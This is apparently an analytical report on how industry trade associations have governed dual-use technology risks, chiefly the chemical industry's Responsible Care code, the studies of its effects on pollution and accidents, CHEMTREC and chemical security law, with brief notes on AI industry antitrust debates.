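# How industry trade associations have governed dual-use technology risks

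## Trade associations, dual-use technology and how to judge a record

A trade association is an organisation that competing firms in one industry fund to pursue their common interests. Most associations lobby, and in the chemical, biotechnology, drone and nuclear industries, they and similar bodies have also written safety codes, argued for and against safety laws, and responded when a plant leaked or a customer misused a product. AI developers have begun to form such bodies too. Scholars disagree about how much of this work has improved safety, partly because they disagree about what to compare it with.

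### What a trade association is

According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), most American trade associations are nonprofits that firms join by choice and fund mainly through dues, and a board of executives from member firms sets policy. The associations lobby and litigate for their industry and give members training, market information and group discounts. The US Internal Revenue Service exempts these "business leagues" from income tax if they work to improve conditions for a whole line of business rather than for particular firms. They may lobby on anything relevant to that purpose, but they may have to either tell members how much of their dues went to lobbying or pay a tax on the spending.

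This structure makes strict safety rules hard to establish. The executives who vote on a code run the firms that would have to follow it, and a firm that dislikes the result can leave. Leaving is easier because a firm outside the association still benefits from much of the association's lobbying.

Three other kinds of body do similar work. A standards body writes technical specifications, usually through a process open to people outside the industry. Mueller and Yoo (2026) describe voluntary consensus standards as the product of "open, multistakeholder processes". A professional society's members are individual practitioners, such as engineers, rather than firms. A self-regulatory organisation is funded by its industry and writes and enforces rules for its members, often under a government regulator. The usual example is FINRA, which oversees US brokers. It can inspect and expel firms, while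 the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews its rules, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, distinguishes self-regulatory organisations from voluntary self-regulation by their statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight, none of which an ordinary trade association has.

In practice the categories overlap. Gavoor (2026), in *Governing AI Without Agencies*, describes a range from voluntary codes to bodies with enforceable rules, audits and sanctions, and an association can move along it.

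### Why one firm's failure becomes everyone's problem

Dual-use technology has legitimate uses but can also cause serious harm if misused. Chlorine and phosgene are ordinary industrial chemicals, and armies have used both as weapons. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), note that the US government's inventory of toxic factory emissions lists them alongside methanol and food colouring. Synthetic DNA, drones and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) are also dual-use. Firms that sell these products risk accidents on their own premises, and they also face the risk that a buyer or thief will use a product to harm someone. An industry code that covers only what happens on a firm's premises does not address misuse by buyers or thieves elsewhere.

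When something goes wrong, outsiders often cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, so they blame the industry. Its firms therefore share a reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) gives the example of Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste dumps. The government could not work out which firms had filled the dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee. The founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear operators' safety body, described the same problem after the Three Mile Island reactor accident: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

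Barnett and King also estimated how accidents at US chemical firms affected the share prices of other firms in the industry, using the five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before December 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of chemicals by about 0.3 per cent. In the five years after Bhopal, the drop was about 1.1 per cent. After the industry launched its Responsible Care code, it was negligible.

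The 0.3 per cent figure warrants some caution because only about 4 per cent of the observations predate Bhopal. Share prices also measure what investors fear, not how safe the plants are. Still, the pattern fits what chemical executives said at the time, that after Bhopal any firm's accident had become a problem for all of them.

### The free rider, with numbers

Firms that share a reputation have a reason to police each other, but each also has a reason to leave the policing to the others. Some invented figures show why.

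A hypothetical industry has ten firms of equal size. Following a safety code costs each firm 4 million dollars a year. Each firm that ignores the code adds 5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious accident somewhere in the industry, and an accident costs each firm 20 million dollars in lost sales and new regulation. So each firm that ignores the code adds 1 million dollars a year (5 per cent of 20 million) to the expected losses of every firm, itself included.

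| Firms following the code | Yearly chance of an accident | Expected yearly cost to a firm that follows it | Expected yearly cost to a firm that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0% | 4 million | – |
| Nine | 5% | 5 million | 1 million |
| None | 50% | – | 10 million |

All ten firms would rather be in the top row than the bottom one. But any firm that drops the code saves 4 million and adds only 1 million to its own expected loss, so it gains 3 million whatever the other nine do. This free rider costs the rest of the industry 9 million.

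A penalty can fix this if a firm expects it to cost more than 3 million a year. If inspectors catch only half the offenders, the fine has to exceed 6 million. A firm's size can also fix it. If an accident would cost one very large firm 100 million, lowering the risk by 5 percentage points would be worth 5 million a year to that firm alone, and it would pay 4 million for the code even if nobody else did. Following the economist Mancur Olson, King and Lenox argue that DuPont bore so much of the chemical industry's reputation that joining made sense regardless of free riders.

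The table leaves out the people living next to the plant. If an accident did a billion dollars of damage to them, the firms would still weigh only their own $200 million, so a code that suits the industry perfectly could be much too weak for everybody else. The firms can also protect that $200 million by persuading the public to blame them less. King and Lenox observe that a fishermen's union has to protect the fish, whereas a trade association can try to change perceptions instead.

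### Two theories of what codes do

King and Lenox set out a theory of how associations might spread good practice without formal penalties. Embarrassment can push a lagging firm to improve, for example when a closed meeting of chief executives hears which firm is behind. Norms can shift, so that managers come to see a product's whole life as their responsibility, not just what happens at the plant. Firms also learn from each other, and they will adopt some of what they learn without being forced because it saves money. On this theory, the worst performers should improve most, since they have the most to learn and face the most pressure.

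The rival theory is that firms free ride. If nobody checks, a firm with a poor record has the most to gain from signing a code, because membership makes it look like everyone else. It can then skip the expensive changes the code calls for, which is known as symbolic adoption. King and Lenox liken membership to insurance, because after an accident the firm can point to the code as evidence that it took care. On this theory, members should be dirtier than average when they join, and should then improve at the same rate as non-members or more slowly.

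Critics add that a code can help an industry politically even when it changes nothing in the plants. Nash suggests that codes serve mainly to deflect regulation, and Barnett and King note that an association might reduce the threat of regulation through joint lobbying or advertising while its members perform as before. Adopting voluntary measures to prevent or weaken a law is called forestalling.

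The founders' motives do not settle which theory is right. Nash found that only about seven of the thousands of national associations in the United States had environmental codes. Most of the seven represented industries that the public distrusted, that sold to other manufacturers rather than to consumers, and that a few large firms dominated. Drug makers had no plans for a code, although side effects kill many people, because patients see the benefits of medicine for themselves. So fear of public opinion explains why codes appear. But an industry that fears the public might fix its plants or hire better lobbyists, and many industries do some of each.

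### What antitrust law allows

Penalties may solve the free-rider problem, but associations seldom impose them, partly because dues-paying members are reluctant and partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. US courts treat some agreements as illegal outright. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a legal analysis, explains that boycotts by competitors, including joint refusals to make certain products, usually fall into this class. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their harms to competition against their benefits to it. Safety does not obviously count as such a benefit. In the National Society of Professional Engineers case of 1978, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding that the society had defended as protecting the public.

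In the ten-firm example, nine firms that agreed to cut off the tenth could be taken to court, where the tenth would say that they were punishing a cheaper rival. Lawyers warn associations about this risk. Wolters Kluwer's *Passing Go* advises against membership standards that require firms to cut off business partners or reduce output.

Antitrust law still allows associations to place some restrictions on their members. The FTC, a federal antitrust agency, made an association of skating coaches drop its broad ban on soliciting each other's pupils but let it keep narrow limits where a skater's safety may justify them, such as during a lesson. Nash reports that the National Association of Chemical Distributors expelled nine companies that refused an on-site audit. Associations that cite antitrust as the reason for having no penalties at all probably overstate the legal limit.

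Joint lobbying has far stronger legal protection. In *Collaboration Guidelines* (2026), a letter to the antitrust agencies, more than fifty associations asked for an explicit "safety zone" for association membership and joint advocacy. The signatories included the main American chemical and biotechnology associations and several technology ones. They cited court rulings that the First Amendment protects competitors who lobby together, even when they want the government to shut out their rivals. Punishing a member who ignores a safety code is therefore legally riskier for an association than lobbying against a safety law, which carries little risk.

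In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace of development. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded, without naming Anthropic, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while also lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Days later, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported a suit alleging that the four firms had already coordinated a slowdown.

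Most antitrust specialists seem to want something in between. For the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of them considered whether AI firms need special protection to cooperate on safety. Nearly all rejected a congressional exemption, but many favoured agency guidance, such as letters assessing a specific plan in advance. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

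### The test

An association advanced safety if its action lowered risk below what firms and law would otherwise have achieved. It deflected safety if it weakened, delayed or displaced a stronger safeguard without giving equal protection. Forestalling a law can therefore be acceptable, as when a voluntary code protects people just as well and takes effect sooner. An association can advance safety with its code and deflect it with its lobbying in the same year. Some actions do neither, such as a code that only repeats existing legal requirements.

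Applying the test to an industry means looking at four things:

- The code, and who checks it. Checks range from a firm's own report to third-party certification, in which an outside auditor confirms that the firm meets the code. It also matters what the auditor looks at. Nash contrasts an audit that confirms a chemical distributor has a written procedure for unloading trucks with one that describes how its workers actually unload them.
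- Lobbying: which safeguards the association supported or opposed, what it offered in their place, and what the final law contained.
- Incident response, meaning what the association did after an accident or misuse. Emergency help, shared information and a tighter code count for more than a press statement.
- The measured outcome, such as emissions, injuries or dangerous orders refused. Opinion polls and share prices measure reputation.

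An association's effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same industry without it. For example, chemical emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, and Responsible Care began in the middle of that period. But factories had to start reporting their emissions to the government in 1987, which put pressure on every firm, and firms outside the association were also cutting emissions. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole decline to Responsible Care.

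Comparing members with non-members is better, but firms choose whether to join, so the two groups may differ from the start. King and Lenox found that members initially polluted more than other firms in their sectors, though they allow that members may simply have reported their emissions more honestly. The code may also have changed how non-members behaved, for example by turning activists' attention on them. If so, their record doesn't show how firms would have behaved without the code.

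Misuse is even harder to study than accidents. Serious accidents are too rare to reveal much about any one firm, and some kinds of misuse, such as an attack with a virus built from mail-order DNA, might never happen, with or without an industry code. The effect of lobbying is also hard to judge, because a bill that an association opposed might have failed anyway. Associations have good reason to tell their members that lobbying defeated the bill, and critics have reasons to say the same.

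Barnett and King warn against inferring what an institution does from the problem it might solve, a mistake they call "bad functionalism", a phrase from the sociologist Mark Granovetter. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that a code prevented a law because no law followed it. Avoiding both mistakes requires evidence beyond the industry's own account of itself, such as successive drafts of a bill or emissions figures that firms must report by law. King and Lenox had such figures for the chemical industry, but they wrote that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

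## The chemical industry's Responsible Care code and what it changed

Responsible Care is the safety and environmental code of the chemical industry's trade associations. It began in Canada, and by 2000 associations in 45 countries had adopted some version of it. The American version is unusually easy to study because American factories must report their toxic emissions and serious accidents to the government.

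### How Bhopal turned a statement into a code

In *Responsible Care*, Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004) trace the Canadian code to what Dow Canada learned in the early 1980s when it polled people at different distances from its plants. Those living within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, while those farther away judged Dow by what they thought of chemical companies in general. Most Canadians would therefore never notice how well Dow ran its plants.

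The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association issued a nonbinding one-page statement of good intentions in 1979. A dozen members signed it in 1983. Others held back, partly because their lawyers worried that a judge might use the statement as the standard of care after an accident. Two events in 1984 led the association to make the commitment a condition of membership that year and to ask members to audit the safety of their plants. A poll showed that the public widely distrusted the industry, and in December the Bhopal leak killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, by Barnett and King's account.

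The Canadian statement is older than Bhopal, but Bhopal helped make it binding. American executives drew a more direct link. Robert Kennedy, who ran Union Carbide after the disaster, recalled that "it was Bhopal that finally put us on the path" to Responsible Care. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which later renamed itself the American Chemistry Council, started in 1985 with a programme for informing neighbours and planning for emergencies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) dates the full code to 1988, while King and Lenox date it to October 1989. Both dates are probably right, since King and Lenox also note that the members ratified the programme in October 1989, and the association could have launched it the year before.

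Both associations were fairly open about their motives. The American association wanted to improve its members' performance and thereby their image, after the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 per cent in a decade. The Canadian association also hoped to head off stricter laws, as the federal government was reviewing its powers over toxic substances.

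### What members had to do, and who checked

Members of the American association had to accept ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Three codes dealt with the plant itself: pollution prevention, process safety, and employee health and safety. Another dealt with neighbours and emergency planning. The distribution and product stewardship codes covered chemicals after they left the plant, and firms were expected to check how suppliers and customers performed and to train them where necessary. This could help with careless customers but probably not with malicious ones. The association added a security code only in 2002.

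The codes specified what firms had to set up but not the results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each firm decide how much to reduce. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. According to an association publication, companies "move at the pace that's right for them", as long as they keep reporting progress. The association's policy was to expel any firm that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox wrote, about ten years after the launch. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By contrast, the American nuclear operators' institute had twice passed its own assessments to the government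 regulator.

In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer and environmental organisation, tested the code by telephoning 192 member facilities and asking nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. Based on percentages from Li and colleagues, only about 19 facilities answered all nine. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by people from other chemical firms, but these were not audits and did not look for breaches of the law. When the group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

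Canada's version was stricter. Its association put draft codes before a National Advisory Panel of 12 unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, and a typical code went through six or seven drafts. From 1994, external teams verified each member's performance, and some teams included local residents. The association asked one firm to leave for neglecting public outreach.

Even in Canada, breaking the law did not automatically lead to expulsion. The chemical company Tioxide was a member in 1995, when it received the largest penalty imposed until then under federal environmental law. Association officials argued that some violations are minor, and that other members can no longer put pressure on a firm once it is expelled, though its accidents still damage their reputation. The argument is reasonable, but it applies to almost any offender, so it also explains why associations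 expel so few.

### What the industry got in return

The Canadian association had long said that voluntary programmes need "a government willing to actually regulate" behind them. But according to Moffet and colleagues, during the 1990s it increasingly cited Responsible Care as a reason not to regulate its members. When the government set out to strengthen the Canadian Environmental Protection Act, the association and its members lobbied against some of the new powers. Critics found this especially troubling because the Act itself restricted nobody and would only have made later restrictions easier to impose.

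Association officials also credited the code with making the government more willing to accept voluntary commitments instead of rules, for example on benzene emissions. This reduced safety if the commitments cut benzene less than a rule would have.

American members seem to have faced less scrutiny from safety inspectors. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, looked at planned workplace-safety inspections, the only kind that a facility's current performance does not trigger. Members had fewer of these, and the inspections may have been more lenient, although the overall chance of an inspection was no lower. This made sense if members really were safer, because inspectors could spend their time elsewhere, but otherwise the code was weakening a government safeguard.

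The code also appears to have protected the industry's reputation among investors. Barnett and King found that accidents did less damage to share prices after the code began. The change came from accidents at member firms, but it helped non-members as much as members, so a firm could benefit without joining. Barnett and King think openness explains the effect. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and people who already knew a plant's risks may have read less into an accident there.

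The general public was harder to convince. In a 1999 survey for the Canadian association, respondents thought the industry did "no better than a fair job" of minimising risks to health and the environment.

### Whether members polluted less

Canadian members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 per cent between 1992 and 1999, while their output grew. Over the same period the government introduced compulsory emissions reporting, ran a voluntary scheme of its own and set legal limits on some substances. Officials and environmental advocates told Moffet and colleagues that the code had helped to spread the cuts to all members rather than just a few leaders. The Canadian figures include no comparison group, so they cannot show whether the code had this effect.

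King and Lenox compared Responsible Care's American members with other chemical firms, using data on 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity. To account for plant size, they predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees, separately for each sector and year, and scored the plant by the gap between its actual and predicted emissions.

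Members improved more slowly than non-members on this measure. The result was statistically significant in the main models but disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics. That second test has little statistical power because it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. There was no sign in either analysis that membership sped up improvement.

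The study also found that the industry as a whole began to improve faster after 1990, but Responsible Care members kept to roughly their earlier pace. Non-members accounted for the acceleration, perhaps because the code had drawn activists' attention to them.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* raised two objections. First, firms chose whether to join, and nobody knows in advance which way that biases the comparison. The code would look worse than it is if firms joined for help because they found pollution hard to cut, and better if firms that were about to clean up anyway joined for the publicity. Second, King and Lenox had estimated plant sizes in earlier years from output data that plants may have reported inconsistently. A plant whose production fell by a fifth might report the ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

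To account for firms choosing whether to join, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables, meaning factors that make a firm more likely to join but do not otherwise affect the outcome. One set came from a company's other plants. For example, if local politics forced Dow to clean up in New Jersey, joining the programme would become cheaper for Dow, and its Louisiana plant would become a member without having faced that pressure itself. Another set included whether the firm had belonged to the association before the code existed.

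A 2013 study covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership of Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of that decline.

That number depends on the assumption that cleaning up in New Jersey doesn't also help in Louisiana. It could help if, for instance, engineers carry a new process from one plant to the other, as large chemical companies presumably try to do. The researchers ran statistical tests of their instruments, but such tests mainly show whether the instruments agree with each other, and they could all share the same flaw. A preliminary version with fewer plants found an increase in only some of its models. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain,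 but the evidence that there was no reduction is much stronger, because King and Lenox also found none using a different method.

### Whether members had fewer accidents

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, also studied accidents, where the code did better. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers 304 accidents at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, each of which killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had more of these accidents than other plants, but members were also different kinds of firm. Once the researchers adjusted for that, membership appeared to prevent 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of 69.3 per cent.

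Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's instrument for Responsible Care membership was the share of a firm's toxic emissions that the law classes as hazardous air pollutants. Firms had to cut these pollutants anyway, so a firm with a high share gave up little by signing a pollution code. The share predicted membership well, so the instrument was not statistically weak, but it is unclear whether the share affects accidents other than through membership. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that it doesn't, since equipment that burns off fumes does nothing to stop falls or pressure build-ups. Still, firms that emit mostly hazardous pollutants may also run more dangerous processes, and the study's controls for pollution intensity might not fully account for this.

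The model's output is a stronger reason for caution. The right-hand column of the table covers accidents that involved leaks, fires, explosions or high pressure, and accidents in which investigators found a breach of safety rules related to the code.

| Accidents per 100 plants a year | All serious accidents | Process-safety and code-related accidents only |
|---|---|---|
| Non-members, actual | 1.12 | 0.74 |
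| Members, actual | 1.59 | 1.19 |
| Members, as modelled with the code | 1.32 | 0.95 |
| Members, as modelled without the code | 4.31 | 6.70 |

According to the bottom row, members without the code would have had almost four times as many serious accidents as non-members actually had. The row also implies that they would have had more process-safety and code-related accidents than accidents of all kinds, which is impossible because the first group is part of the second. The contradiction was possible because the researchers estimated the two columns separately, but it suggests that the model exaggerates how dangerous members would have been, and therefore how much the code helped. The main result was also significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is looser than the usual 5 per cent.

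Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also used propensity score matching, which compares member plants with outside plants that looked equally likely to belong to the programme. They found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Members' actual rate was 1.59, so this is a cut of a little under 30 per cent from the rate implied without the programme. Matching adjusts only for differences that appear in the data, but 0.66 is more believable than 2.99 and would still be a substantial benefit. Using the smaller estimate, the researchers put the avoided losses at about $180 million a year.

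Any benefit from the code may have been temporary. In their 2014 conference paper, Li and colleagues used a similar model and found no significant reduction in accidents between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the code may have helped mainly the early joiners, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

### How one code could go with fewer accidents and more pollution

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to how much a firm gains from each goal. Preventing accidents lowers insurance and legal costs, and firms can often do it through closer management. Reducing pollution tends to require new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals involved, so a firm might see no return on the investment.

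This can't be the whole explanation, because non-members also save money when they prevent accidents. The researchers propose that executives overlook worthwhile precautions until something forces them to pay attention, such as having to sign an annual report or face other chief executives at a regional meeting. That is plausible, but it is conjecture, because nobody measured how much attention executives paid or what firms spent on either goal. Some evidence also suggests that the attention did not spread far below the executives. In a 1995 survey by the American association, 35 per cent of the industry's employees did not know what Responsible Care was.

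Another possible explanation is that a code meant to protect the industry's reputation might concentrate on explosions, because they make the news and emissions mostly don't. The largest effect should then be on fatal accidents, which are the most visible. The estimated effect on those was smaller and not statistically significant, although there were only about a hundred of them, too few to settle the question. Emissions were also visible to some extent, since firms had to report them publicly.

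Selection into membership matters because the contrast between the accident and pollution results appears only after statistical adjustment. In the raw data, members had both more accidents and more pollution than non-members. The two studies adjusted in different ways, which could explain part of the contrast, but probably not all of it, because matching also showed fewer accidents among members.

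Another possible reason is that members report their emissions more fully, a possibility King and Lenox allowed for in their own data. Deaths are much harder to undercount. This explanation for the 15.9 per cent remains a guess.

### Outside auditors from 2005

By 2002 the association had concluded that the code was losing its value. Government rules had caught up with its requirements, outside groups had lost interest, and some members were distancing themselves from it. In June of that year the association approved mandatory certification by outside auditors. From 2005 every member had to have its management system certified, first by the end of 2007 and then every three years. Firms could certify to either the association's own system or a version that added Responsible Care to ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management.

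Critics had asked for this change. King and Lenox had argued that a code needs "informed outsiders" to judge members and penalise those that fall short, and had welcomed the association's first steps in that direction. The change also made a good natural experiment, because it applied only to members and took effect on a known date.

Economists tested the effect of certification with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change among members with the change among non-members. If members' accidents fell from 2.0 to 1.5 per 100 plants after certification while non-members' fell from 1.5 to 1.0, the estimated effect would be zero because both groups improved by the same amount.

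*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that Responsible Care's third-party certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) followed 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the chance or severity of accidents. Both results held after accounting for the fact that firms choose whether to join.

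The accident result is the weaker of the two. If accidents were about as common as in the earlier study, the sample would have contained only around 130 of them, and a moderate improvement could easily have gone undetected. Firms also knew from 2002 that auditors were coming. Any that prepared early would have made the years before certification look better and the effect of certification look smaller.

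There is now little evidence that auditors help where a code is failing. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues reasoned that auditors do help in such cases, as with pollution, and add little where a code already works, as with accidents. They cited an early version of the emissions study, which found that certification reduced members' pollution. The published version of that study no longer found the reduction.

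Responsible Care's auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. They certified that a firm had a system for managing its emissions, but a firm can run such a system faithfully without reducing its emissions. This explanation is less certain because some studies have found that plants certified under ISO 14001, which also covers a management system, did improve. Nobody has tested what would have happened if Responsible Care's auditors had been able to fail a firm for its results.

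### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Responsible Care is still running, and the association has revised it several times, including in 2012, when it added codes for product safety and process safety. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) states that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits.

The association now publishes much more about results than it did in the 1990s. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) reports these changes among members since 2017:

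- The rate of recordable injuries and illnesses fell by 26 per cent for employees and 11 per cent for contractors.
- The most serious class of process safety events, known as Tier 1, fell by 24 per cent. Of the events that remained, 88 per cent were of low severity.
- Distribution incidents fell by 26 per cent.

In July 2026 the association announced that employees' injury rate had reached a record low for the third year in a row, in records going back to 1993. The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that since 2017 greenhouse gas intensity has fallen by 14 per cent, sulphur oxide intensity by 39 per cent and nitrogen oxide intensity by 15 per cent.

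These figures are good evidence that members' workplaces have become safer. The process safety figure is the most relevant to the risk of another Bhopal, because injury rates also include ordinary falls and cuts. The environmental figures are harder to interpret, since "intensity" means emissions per unit of output. If output grew by 20 per cent while greenhouse gas intensity fell by 14 per cent, total emissions would rise by about 3 per cent.

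None of the figures shows what the code contributed, because none compares members with similar firms outside the programme. The association claims a worker safety rate five times better than that of American manufacturing as a whole, but it notes on the same page, *Environmental, Health, Safety & Security*, that injury rates throughout chemical manufacturing are far below the manufacturing average. Some of that advantage is therefore shared by chemical firms outside the programme. Comparing members with non-member chemical plants would be fairer, and economists had to assemble that comparison themselves from government records.

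## Chemical plant security, accident rules and emergency response

The American Chemistry Council runs CHEMTREC, the Chemical Transportation Emergency Center, a telephone line that firefighters or anyone else can call at any hour when a chemical leaks, spills or burns. It is about 17 years older than Responsible Care. The council has also lobbied for many years on federal chemical security and safety laws. It came to support the law meant to keep terrorists away from dangerous chemicals but has opposed large parts of the rules meant to prevent accidents.

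### How the emergency line works

CHEMTREC grew out of a 1969 meeting between the US Department of Transportation and the association about emergencies involving chemicals in transit. The association set up the centre in 1970. Its members wrote more than 1,600 cards, each describing a commonly transported chemical, and the phone line became fully operational in September 1971. The department formally recognised CHEMTREC as a source of advice in 1980.

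When a firefighter calls CHEMTREC about an overturned lorry whose load is leaking, the specialist who answers asks what has happened, what the crew has done so far, how many people are hurt and what the material is. USPS, the American postal service, tells its staff that CHEMTREC can usually give hazard warnings from only the product's name and the nature of the problem. According to Firehouse's *Do You Have an Emergency Involving Chemicals?*, the specialist also asks for the product's identification number, the carrier, the shipper and the destination if the caller has the shipping papers.

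The advice comes from the product's safety data sheet or, if that isn't available, from general guidance for its transport class. CHEMTREC's specialists then contact the shipper for more detailed help. They can also bring in the manufacturer's experts, a poison centre or a mutual aid scheme, in which firms help at each other's accidents, but CHEMTREC doesn't send anyone to the scene.

Firms contribute money, data sheets and their experts' time. In 1980 the association paid the full cost, which The Christian Science Monitor's *Emergencies hot line in chemical transport* put at $600,000 to $700,000 a year for a full-time staff of eight. Companies now register to print CHEMTREC's emergency number on their shipping papers and packaging, and CHEMTREC bills them based partly on how many incidents they have. Federal law requires most shippers of hazardous materials to give an emergency number that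 someone answers around the clock. This gives firms outside the association a reason to pay too, which avoids much of the free-rider problem.

CHEMTREC (2024) counted 32,184 leaks or spills and 2,443 human exposures in 2023. Many incidents are minor, and Firehouse reported that as many as half involve five gallons of product or less. These figures show that people use the hotline, but not how many injuries it prevents. It very probably prevents some, because firefighters often don't know what is in a tank and can find out from the manufacturer. Association members can also agree on this kind of safety work easily, since none of them has to redesign a plant or turn away a customer.

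### The Security Code of 2002

The attacks of 11 September 2001 raised the possibility that terrorists would blow up a chemical tank near a city or steal its contents. In June 2002 the association added a Security Code to Responsible Care and required members to follow it. Each firm had to rank its sites by risk, assess their vulnerabilities by an approved method and improve their security by set deadlines. Someone from outside the firm, such as a local fire or police official, then had to confirm that the physical improvements were in place.

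Congress's audit office noted in 2003 that the outside reviewers did not have to judge whether a firm's security assessment was sound or its improvements were adequate. A firm could therefore pass even if its assessment had missed its most exposed tank.

The code also covered few plants. At the time, about 15,000 American sites held enough of certain toxic or flammable chemicals to fall under the federal accident-prevention rule. The association's members ran roughly 1,000 of them, or 7 per cent. Members tended to be large producers, so they probably held more than 7 per cent of the dangerous chemicals. But the other sites included waterworks with tanks of chlorine, as well as refineries, warehouses and farm suppliers. Some of these followed guidelines from other associations, but only a law could make all of them do so.

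### Senator Corzine's bill and safer processes

Jon Corzine, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, had proposed such a law in autumn 2001. Corzine's bill would have told the government to identify the plants of greatest concern. Those plants would then have had to assess their vulnerabilities and, where practicable, adopt inherently safer technology, which means redesigning a process so that less can go wrong. A plant can do this in four main ways:

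- keep smaller quantities of a hazardous substance
- replace it with something less hazardous
- use it under milder conditions or in a less hazardous form
- simplify the equipment so that operators make fewer mistakes

Supporters of the bill argued that removing a dangerous chemical from a plant would prevent its release even if fences and guards failed. Washington's main sewage plant had done this soon after the attacks, when it replaced its railcars of chlorine gas with a form of bleach. The change removed the risk of a toxic cloud drifting over the capital.

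The association objected that process design was a matter of safety engineering, not security, and that officials in Washington could not judge thousands of different processes. It also argued that a redesign can move a risk without reducing it. For example, a plant that halves its stock of a chemical may need twice as many deliveries, which adds risk on the roads. This is a good argument against a rule that orders the same change everywhere, but a weaker one against a requirement to study the alternatives and adopt the practicable ones, because a study could account for the extra deliveries.

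A Senate committee approved the bill unanimously in July 2002. The association and other industry groups then lobbied hard against it, several Republicans who had voted for it withdrew their support, and the full Senate never voted on it. Industry lobbying was probably one reason, but the bill might have failed anyway, because the Senate was also busy creating the Department of Homeland Security and Republicans won control of the chamber that November. For the next five years, most chemical plants had no federal security standards designed for them.

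### The security programme the industry supported

By the middle of the decade the association was asking for federal regulation. Its members were already paying for security under the code while other firms were not, and a national law would bind both. Congress authorised the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2006, and the programme began in 2007. The law barred the department from rejecting a plant's security plan for lacking a particular measure. Officials could therefore require a plant to protect its chlorine but could not tell it to stop using chlorine. In 2009 the House passed a bill that would have let the department order some plants to adopt safer processes. The association opposed that power, and the bill died in the Senate.

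According to GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit office, owners of any of more than 300 listed chemicals had to report holdings above a set quantity. By 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, had classed about 3,200 of some 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. Those plants had to meet 18 performance standards, in areas such as perimeter security, access and computer systems. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order a plant to correct its failings. The problems they found included unmonitored intrusion alarms and incomplete background checks.

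CISA also compared the names of workers and unescorted visitors with the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot see. It vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. The vetting cost CISA about $500,000 a year for around eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match, not counting what companies spent. Being on the watchlist does not prove that someone planned an attack, but the vetting was cheap if even one of the 13 did.

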